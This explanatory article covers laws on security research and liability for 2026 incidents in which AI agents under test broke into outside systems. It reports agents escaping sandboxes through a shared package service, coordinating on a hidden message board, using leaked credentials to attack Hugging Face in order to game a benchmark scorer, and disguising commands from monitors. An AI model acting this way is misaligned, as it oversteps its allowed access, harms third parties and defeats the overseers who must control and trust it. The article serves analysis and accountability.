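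Even if this researcher could get chartered status, it would not be a natural qualification for her, because it certifies competence in cybersecurity and her work may be closer to psychology or linguistics. As under the American charging policy, a test for biased advice might also not count as security research.

A narrow defence could even weaken her position. At present, she would argue that she needed no defence because the company had consented to her using the chatbot. If Parliament expressly protected scanning by chartered professionals, a prosecutor might argue that Parliament must have regarded more intrusive testing by anyone else as criminal. The bill could rule out that argument by stating that the defence does not widen the offence. The reported plans would not stop the company from closing her account or suing her for breach of contract.

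### Portugal and Belgium

Portugal created its exemption in December 2025, when Decree-Law 125/2025 added Article 8-A to the country's Cybercrime Law. Belgium's protection took effect in February 2023, and a law of April 2024 replaced the original rules with more detailed ones. Neither country requires a researcher to be a citizen or hold a professional qualification.

| Condition | UK, as reported | Portugal | Belgium |
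|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | British nationals with accreditation | Anyone | Anyone |
| Permitted activity | Scanning | Access or interception needed to identify a flaw | What is necessary and proportionate to verify a flaw |
| Purpose | To find and report flaws | Solely to find flaws and improve security by disclosing them | No fraudulent intent or intent to harm |
| Payment | Not reported | Nothing beyond ordinary professional pay | No separate condition |
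| Reporting | Details not reported | Immediately, to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre | In brief within 24 hours and in full within 72, to the owner and the national centre |

The Belgian law deals best with the problem of proof, because it expressly allows a researcher to verify that a flaw exists. She may not go further than verification requires, so she might be able to defend reading one stranger's record, but not fifty. Portuguese law limits a researcher to what she needs to identify the flaw, and withdraws protection if she disrupts a service or deletes data. It also bans some methods outright, including denial-of-service attacks, phishing, password theft and malware. She must keep any data she obtains confidential and delete it within ten days of the owner fixing the flaw.

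Both countries impose more requirements on researchers after they discover a vulnerability than before. The reporting rules might have helped the Maltese students in the FreeHour case, because an official body would have received their report as well as the company. However, the students' question about a reward could have caused them trouble in Portugal, where researchers must not seek financial gain from their discoveries.

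The London researcher would be better off working in Lisbon or Brussels, though the law there might still not protect her. A jailbreak that produces scam emails is arguably a security flaw. Portugal also bans social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access), but a court would have to stretch the term to cover manipulating a chatbot. If she sent the emails to strangers, she would clearly break the ban on phishing.

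Her larger difficulty in Belgium would be publication, because she needs the national centre's consent before she discloses a flaw publicly, which could delay an academic paper. Needing the centre's consent is still better than needing the developer's, since the centre has no product to protect. Neither law would protect her from an American prosecution if the servers were in Virginia, or oblige the developer to keep her account open.

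### Germany's draft

Germany came close to adopting a simpler rule. In November 2024 its justice ministry published a draft under which access to a computer would not count as unauthorised if the person intended to find a security flaw, intended to report it to someone able to deal with it, such as the operator, the manufacturer or the federal cybersecurity agency, and needed the access to find the flaw. The draft set no nationality or accreditation requirement and no fixed deadline for the report. These omissions would have made the rule easier to satisfy than the Belgian law, but also easier for an intruder to invoke after being arrested.

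The governing coalition collapsed within days, and parliament never voted on the draft. The next coalition promised in its 2025 agreement to give security researchers legal certainty while preventing abuse, and left the details to a new bill.

German law is therefore a little more restrictive than British industry implied when it listed Germany among the countries with less restrictive laws. The German offence is narrower than section 1 in one respect, since it applies only to someone who overcomes a protection against access. But German courts have read that requirement broadly enough to convict the programmer who reported a database password he had found. Under the 2024 draft, he might have avoided conviction if he could show that he needed to log in to find the flaw.

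## AI agents that entered outside systems during tests in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Nobody running the tests had chosen those organisations as targets, whereas the laws in Portugal and Belgium protect people who decide to look for flaws in somebody's system. Developers and governments run such tests to measure how well a model can hack before they decide what safeguards it needs. They usually switch off the safeguards that make a model refuse, because refusals would prevent them from measuring its skill.

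### OpenAI's test and its safeguards

ExploitGym is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for measuring what models can do. In each task, an agent has to exploit a flaw in software and retrieve a secret string called a flag. In July 2026 OpenAI was using it to test several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sold to the public, and a research model that it never intended to release. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in the test.

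OpenAI did not intend the agents to reach the internet. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and could install software only through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally. But Artifactory itself had internet access so that it could fetch the packages. When OpenAI (2026) first admitted its involvement, it called this environment "highly isolated", which overstated the isolation because the sandbox depended heavily on one shared service.

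According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, the standing instructions that discourage its commercial agents from overstepping, and the second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI also did not monitor the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, although it did monitor this in much of its other internal work. Removing the classifiers was necessary to measure the models' full ability. Leaving out the monitoring is harder to justify, since a monitor that only alerts staff does not lower a model's score.

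OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the danger, which it described in the same report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory during training | An internal team noticed unauthorised internet access and messages between agents |
| 27 June | Probed the research network | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to stop |
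| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory, after taking administrator control of it | OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it, then resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Got back onto the internet through Artifactory | None until 19 July |

The responders on 27 June knew which test was causing the trouble and let it continue, so better detection alone would not have prevented the incident. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepted that some early signals should have triggered a response sooner. It said the managers who handled the July outage had not understood the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

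### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but on 8 July one of them began leaving messages for others in the names of folders in Artifactory. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what followed. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the folders as a message board by 13 July. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

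The agents inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers, might hold material about ExploitGym. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. The next day, agents used accounts like these to upload datasets built to exploit flaws in the way Hugging Face processed files. The datasets first caused the company's servers to disclose secrets and then to run the agents' commands. Less than 13 hours after the first command ran, agents had administrator-level access to parts of several server clusters.

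Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, dated 9 to 13 July, for its timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to a summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or a related benchmark, CyberGym. The agents also read operational records linked to search queries.

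OpenAI reported that its agents had taken credentials for Hugging Face's databases, internal messaging and cloud services, and copied four private code repositories. The agents moved some private data into public datasets, in one case after encrypting it. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed a change to the company's software, but the change never reached a product. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public.

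Hugging Face still had to rebuild the compromised servers, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. Its staff worked around the clock. The agents did far less damage than their access allowed, but a company cannot assume during an intrusion that the intruder is only trying to cheat on a test.

The agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, two of which they only read. They broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal said its own platform was not compromised. OpenAI said it was notifying the owners of the services directly.

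### How the companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its security system uses language models to sort alerts, and a combination of signals exposed the attack early in the week of 13 July, after agents had spent the weekend moving through its network. Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack and that the company had informed law enforcement. It did not know which model was responsible, but thought the attacker might have used a jailbroken commercial model or one with downloadable weights.

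OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that its own agents were the attackers. The agents had meanwhile turned back to OpenAI's internal network, where on 19 July they took administrator control of a research cluster and set off an alert.

On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service in its records. The companies realised that they were investigating the same incident, and OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

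OpenAI identified its models as the source of the actions against Hugging Face a week after the last one recorded. OpenAI might have taken longer if the agents had not interfered with its own network, although Hugging Face could perhaps have traced the Artifactory address without OpenAI's help.

### Why the agents attacked

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI and Hugging Face had first concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. But within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. They had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

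Many agents recognised that they were going too far. One wrote in its reasoning that the task was to exploit the assigned target, "not external HF", and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. A few refused to take part, and one posted that it was declining because the attack was off task and unethical. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack quickly joined in.

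OpenAI attributed this to reward hacking (getting a good score by an unintended route) and to tasks that may have been impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents seldom gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox. In some training runs, OpenAI had also unknowingly rewarded agents for getting round technical restrictions.

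OpenAI's own findings make the July attack look less exceptional than the "rare and unexpected confluence of events" the company described. The attack was much larger and more skilful than what came before, but in May, during ordinary training tasks unrelated to hacking, agents had already exchanged notes through Artifactory and used strangers' exposed Hugging Face credentials to look for missing files.

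The records also may not be fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI said that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Hugging Face's timeline is a useful check because it draws partly on the company's own logs.

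### Anthropic's four incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. It had found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The intrusions occurred in six of those runs, according to TechSpot, and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by 9 September.

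The first three incidents began in a test environment run by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models for Anthropic. Claude's task was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which it had to break into another machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden information. In its prompts, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and connected it to the internet.

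Anthropic had not intended Claude to have any outside access, but Claude got it without having to break out of a sandbox. While looking for the machine it had been told to attack, it found real machines. In the first three incidents, it gained unauthorised access to production systems, which organisations use for their live services. In one of the four incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where it could have reached people with no connection to the test.

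In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned. Claude had discounted evidence that its surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly, but Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions. In July the company had warned against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents. But in the statement quoted by Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, it acknowledged that Claude had only rarely recognised a real target and stopped without being prompted, which was the behaviour Anthropic most wanted.

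The false instructions partly excuse the models' behaviour. A human tester who had been told that every machine was imaginary might also have attacked a real one at first, but should have stopped as evidence mounted that it was real. Agents in the OpenAI incident had less excuse, since many of them recognised that Hugging Face was a real company outside the scope of their task. Anthropic bears more of the blame for its own incidents because it gave the models false information. TechSpot quoted Anthropic's admission of a "failure of operational security".

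Anthropic found the first three intrusions by reviewing its own records. An organisation that noticed one of them earlier would have seen an intruder, as Hugging Face did, and would have had little reason to suspect a safety test.

### The UK AI Security Institute, Meta and Google

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem between 25 and 28 July. AISI found that in 10 of its 122 attempts to have agents solve two hacking challenges, the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These totals also depend on how often AISI ran each model, so they do not by themselves show that Mythos 5 was more prone to such actions.

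AISI had connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools, but it had not authorised them to attack anyone online. CPO Magazine reports that AISI had given earlier models the same access and judged the risk acceptable because none had attempted a real attack. AISI was not watching the agents as they worked.

That judgment would have been reasonable a few months earlier, but AISI started this evaluation four days after OpenAI announced that its agents, including some running GPT-5.6 Sol, had broken into Hugging Face. The announcement was a good reason to monitor the evaluation live, or at least to limit which sites the agents could reach.

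AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The institute published its account a week later. AISI said in the technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), that the agents' attempts had failed and that it knew of no real-world harm. The low number of affected runs is only mildly reassuring, because an unsanctioned action in one run out of twelve is a high rate for a tester that plans to run thousands.

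Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August 2026 (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### What the testers changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and removed Artifactory from the research environment. By 23 July it had locked down the weights of the research model that had led the attack, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of that model. It also paused a type of training on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of that type was still on hold when OpenAI published its findings on 26 August.

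OpenAI now runs high-risk tests in more strongly isolated sandboxes with no direct route to the internet. Two independent sets of network controls surround the sandboxes, so a flaw in one shared service should not be enough to let an agent out. OpenAI is also training its models to stop or report that a task is impossible instead of looking for increasingly questionable ways to finish it.

The company now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a model with tool access that is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule makes pausing the default, which addresses the mistake of 27 June, when responders had to decide whether there was enough reason to stop the test.

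OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that its commercial instructions and software could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Both figures come from tests run after the incident. OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitors, so they may do less well against an attack that looks different. Monitoring also depends on models continuing to write out their reasoning, as these agents did openly.

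Hugging Face closed the flaws that the agents had used and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes, on any day of the week. After commercial models refused to help with its investigation, it also advised other organisations to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack.

Anthropic began an in-depth analysis of its own incidents and the one at AISI, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed its employees to share confidential information. Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI, which could also remove non-public information from their report. They said that OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions except those noted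 in the text, and they took no payment for the work.

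## Who is liable when an AI agent breaks in

Computer-misuse laws apply to people and organisations, but in the incidents of summer 2026 no person chose the outside computers that the agents entered. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether anyone committed an offence. The leading ruling on who is responsible for an agent's access comes from a case about online shopping.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

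Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an AI agent called the Assistant. At a user's request, it can find and buy things on Amazon through the user's password-protected account. Amazon complained that the Assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and that using it broke Amazon's terms of service. Amazon sued Perplexity under the CFAA and California's equivalent, section 502 of the Penal Code. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney barred the Assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued, because Amazon had not permitted the access, even though its customers had.

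The Ninth Circuit lifted her order on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had previously applied the CFAA to agents of this kind.

The outcome depended on how the Assistant works. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The user's computer carries out those instructions, and Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The court defined access as "entering a computer system itself" and held that the user had done this with the Assistant's help. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook's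 platform without first passing through a user's machine.

The judges also considered whether the Assistant itself could be the one accessing Amazon. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and they read that word to mean a person or a company. They concluded that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). ZwillGen explained that an agent would then be incapable of the intent the statute requires.

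The case could have gone the other way. Judge Eric Tung suggested at the hearing that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a Reuters story on Stockopedia. That would have made Perplexity like the man in *Power Ventures* who had a friend's key but not the bank's permission. The panel instead treated the user as the one entering, partly because of the rule of lenity. The judges worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary people to criminal liability for using an agent.

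The ruling does not entirely remove that worry, because if users are the ones who access Amazon, Amazon might sue them instead. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented alongside McCarthy, asked where the decision left users and pointed to a footnote preserving Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. The judges did not decide whether the access was authorised, so they did not say that these users had done anything unlawful.

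The court also wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It ruled only on the meaning of access in the two statutes, at a preliminary stage, and left Amazon free to bring other claims, such as breach of contract. A company that controlled its agent more closely, or whose servers communicated directly with the website's, might still be liable. Goldman complained that the court had left this line "undefined and currently invisible", which will make lawsuits expensive.

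### When the laboratory is the user

The Ninth Circuit was not considering a developer that runs its own agents, so applying its reasoning to the 2026 incidents is an inference, but the reasoning looks unfavourable to OpenAI. The ExploitGym test had no customer who could be the user. OpenAI chose the tasks and started the agents, which reached Hugging Face from OpenAI's network. If an agent is a tool and the person who uses it is the one who accesses a computer, OpenAI was probably the one who accessed Hugging Face's systems.

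However, Perplexity's customers had asked for specific purchases on Amazon, while nobody at OpenAI had asked for anything from Hugging Face. *Amazon v. Perplexity* helps to identify who is responsible, but a court could hold that OpenAI entered Hugging Face's servers through its agents and still find that it did not do so intentionally.

In the other incidents, even the user is harder to identify. Anthropic told Claude what to do, but Irregular ran the misconfigured test environment. At AISI, British officials ran Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so the institute's position was like that of Perplexity's customers, and the developers' position was closer to Perplexity's. Section 1 of the CMA would be hard to apply to AISI, because it requires a person to know that the access she intends is unauthorised, and AISI appears to have intended only to let its agents download tools.

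### Intent and recklessness under the CFAA

The CFAA's offences of obtaining information and causing damage all require either intentional access or intentional damage, so none of them obviously covers a company that carelessly lets its agents escape.

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a bulletin from the law firm Ballard Spahr, suggests that a prosecutor could use the recklessness standard in offence (a)(5)(B). OpenAI had told highly capable models to exploit software flaws, deliberately switched off safeguards and left the models a restricted connection to the internet. A prosecutor could argue that this was reckless disregard of a known risk.

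That may be a fair description of OpenAI's conduct, but it does not satisfy the offence. Under (a)(5)(B), a person must *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation and, as a result, *recklessly* cause damage. An intruder who deliberately enters a hospital's server and recklessly crashes it commits the offence. If she instead runs an agent in an insecure sandbox, and it escapes and crashes the same server, she does not commit the offence, because she was only reckless about the access.

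Cohen and colleagues also cited *United States v. Morris* (1991), the classic American case about a program that did more than its author wanted. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He meant it to show how poor network security was by spreading without disrupting anything, but it copied itself far faster than he expected and disabled computers at universities and military sites across the United States.

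The Second Circuit upheld Morris's conviction even though he had wanted to expose weak security. Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage, but the court held that the statute as it then stood required proof only that he intended the unauthorised access. He received probation, community service and a fine.

Under *Morris*, an AI developer cannot avoid liability just by showing that nobody picked the victim or was controlling the agent at the time. Morris did not select each computer that his worm entered, and he gave it no directions after releasing it. But he had written the worm to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had built a sandbox, however badly, to keep its agents in.

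The other case that Cohen and colleagues cited, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), has the same limitation. A court in Georgia allowed a claim that Porsche had violated the CFAA by sending cars a remote software update that accidentally damaged them. Porsche sent the update on purpose, so in both cases the access was deliberate and only the damage was unexpected.

The government would have a better case if it could prove that someone at OpenAI knew the agents were inside another organisation's computers and let them continue. Allowing a known intrusion to go on is much easier to call intentional than failing to prevent one. OpenAI's responders let the test continue on 27 June, but at that point the agents were probing OpenAI's own research network. The warning in May could matter more if anyone on the team that noticed the internet access understood that agents were using strangers' Hugging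 Face credentials.

Hugging Face could bring a civil claim under the CFAA, and the cost of rebuilding its servers would surely exceed the $5,000 threshold. But it would still have to prove a violation, including intentional access, and subsection (g) excludes claims for the negligent design of software. An ordinary negligence suit would avoid both problems, because Hugging Face would have to prove carelessness rather than intent. The Ninth Circuit expressly left such claims open in *Amazon v. Perplexity*.

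Cohen and colleagues advised companies to record their reasons for reducing safeguards, the containment they relied on and who approved the decision. They thought this record could be an effective defence to a claim of recklessness. The advice is sensible for safety as well as for law, but a memo acknowledging that agents might escape would also help a prosecutor prove that the company knew the risk.

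### Whether repeated incidents create knowledge

In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) collected sharply different opinions on whether the CFAA applies. Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, said he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current statute. Bailey had helped develop the department's policy against charging good-faith researchers. Under that policy, prosecutors should also be ready to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Proving this would be difficult if everyone at the company believed the agents were still in a sandbox.

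Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the OpenAI incident would make them "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

Ohm's comparison helps show how serious the conduct was, but replacing the agent with an employee also changes how the law applies. American courts can hold a company responsible for a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job, because they attribute the employee's intent to the company. If an agent is a tool, it has no intent to attribute. Ohm seems to recognise this difficulty. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the hearing, he considered it hard to hold anyone liable under existing law when a cybercrime lacked human intent.

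Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks companies can no longer claim they did not know what their agents might do. He argued that only the first organisation to suffer such an incident could claim that. After a second, third or fourth incident, a company that runs the same kind of test acts at least knowingly, in his view.

The facts support Kajunju on foreseeability. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet weeks before they attacked Hugging Face, and AISI began its evaluation four days after OpenAI's announcement. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That total does not by itself show how often the agents reached another organisation's computers, but it weakens any claim that a break-in was unforeseeable.

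Knowing about a risk may not amount to intending the result. A car manufacturer knows that some of its cars will kill people, but few would say it kills them intentionally. For its knowledge to count as intent, an AI company would have to be nearly certain that a particular test would lead to an intrusion, and most tests presumably do not. In 1986 Congress also made it harder to treat knowledge as intent, by changing the mental state required for the offence of obtaining information from "knowingly" to "intentionally". It wanted to focus on people who clearly mean to enter a computer without permission.

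Kajunju's argument would therefore work better under a law that required only knowledge, and section 502 of California's Penal Code is such a law.

### The lawsuits in California

On 29 September 2026, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack on Hugging Face (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). LASST alleges that OpenAI violated section 502 by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission or causing others to access them. It also accuses the company of taking data and introducing a "computer contaminant", a term that covers malicious code.

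The phrase about causing access means that LASST does not have to show that OpenAI's staff accessed anything themselves, but it still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the non-profit argues that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards. LASST quotes some of the agents, which wrote that their conduct was out of scope and unethical. These statements are evidence of what OpenAI knew only if someone at the company was reading them, and OpenAI was not monitoring the agents' reasoning at the time.

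LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026. Under that section, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This stops OpenAI from defending itself by blaming the agents, but it does not prove the claim. OpenAI could accept full responsibility for its agents and still say that it did not know where they were.

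In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit read section 502 as focusing on the person who accesses a computer or causes the access, and cleared Perplexity on that basis. State courts make the final decisions on California law and do not have to follow that reading. Even if they followed it, LASST could argue that OpenAI, unlike Perplexity, was using the agents itself.

LASST may lose before a court considers any of this, because it was not the victim. It sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a plaintiff to show an injury of its own. LASST claims it was injured because its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident. But LASST campaigns on technology risks, so a court might well see those briefings as its normal work rather than an injury.

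Tyler Whitmer, who founded LASST, told WIRED that LASST had sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not taking action. He suspected "structural reasons" for this but did not name them in the remarks that Bot Mutiny quoted. Other victims may not know they have a claim. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure had not detected the intrusions themselves, according to Cohen and colleagues.

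LASST wants an injunction rather than damages. The injunction would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through agents it develops, modifies or uses. OpenAI already has that duty, but if it disobeyed an injunction it could be punished for contempt of court. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

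The state's case avoids several of these weaknesses. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena. He sued OpenAI on 16 November. Bonta does not have to show that the attack injured his office, and the title page of his complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute rather than any computer-misuse law. A public nuisance is a harm to the community at large, such as pollution.

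Under this approach, the state can argue about how OpenAI ran its tests without proving that anyone intended to enter Hugging Face. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards. OpenAI's overstated description of the test environment as "highly isolated" could become important evidence.

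Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. According to the complaint, it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, asked OpenAI for a response but had not received one by publication. California had no simpler way to get the facts because, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains, the state's new law on frontier models did not require OpenAI to report the hack.

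Other states have acted too. In August a coalition of attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, asked a court on 28 September to block the development of models without independent oversight. Such an order would go much further than the injunction LASST wants, because it would restrict research that had harmed nobody.

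### The White House and Congress

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. Section 4 directs the attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. The order specifically mentions using agents to obtain data unlawfully, where somebody then uses the data for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

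The order clearly fits criminals who use agents as tools to break in. It fits the test incidents less well, because the agents sought the data to cheat on a benchmark. Cohen and colleagues wrote that the order and the incidents together may expose companies to criminal and civil liability they did not face a few months earlier. An investigation may now be more likely, but a president cannot add offences to the CFAA or remove its requirement of intent.

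Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want Congress to change the statute itself. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that they had introduced a bill to make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents. By 葉's account, the AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the CFAA in three ways:

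- An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and had failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit hacking offences under the CFAA.

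The rule for developers would fill the gap that Bailey identified. A prosecutor would no longer need to prove that OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face, only that it should have known what its agents could do and had not taken reasonable precautions. OpenAI was running ExploitGym to find out how well its models could hack, so it could hardly deny knowing that they might succeed. The dispute would be over whether its precautions were reasonable, given the sandbox it used and the lack of monitoring.

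A "should have known" standard is a reasonable basis for making a company pay compensation, but a much harsher one for a criminal conviction, since it can cover somebody who made an honest mistake. Murphy said that executives could go to prison if their products caused damage. Bailey doubts that amending the CFAA would help, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. Congress could meet that objection by writing a rule for anyone who recklessly releases a program that enters other people's computers, whether the program is an AI agent or a worm like Morris's.

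The bill faces political obstacles. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that Hawley's call for regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Trump had just presented a safety framework under which AI companies would largely regulate themselves.

Members of Congress have proposed other responses. A House bill from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would create security standards for companies to follow (Sabin, 2026, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*). In October Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A law like Trahan's might give companies in Hugging Face's position a clearer claim without making anyone criminally liable.

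Senator Mark Warner cited the Hugging Face attack when he introduced his AI AGENT Act on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its involvement. He had published a draft on 29 June (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), so the attack cannot have been the original reason for the bill.

### The European Commission and the research exemption

The European Union could punish the developers without proving that they hacked anyone. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, in a story relayed by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both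 companies as soon as that month.

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these tests. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a company puts a model on the market. The exclusion is meant to let developers and universities experiment without first meeting the requirements for a finished product. It seems to clearly cover OpenAI's persistent research model, which the company never intended to release.

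The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the same test, because it was already on sale. The exclusion in Article 2 also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission might say that an agent attacking a real company is in real-world conditions, whatever the developer planned. OpenAI could answer that the phrase refers to deliberate trials outside the laboratory, not to trials that the developer tried and failed to keep inside it. OpenAI's reading fits the wording better, but it would have the odd result that a developer could escape the Act by containing its models badly.

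### Whether wider liability would catch independent researchers

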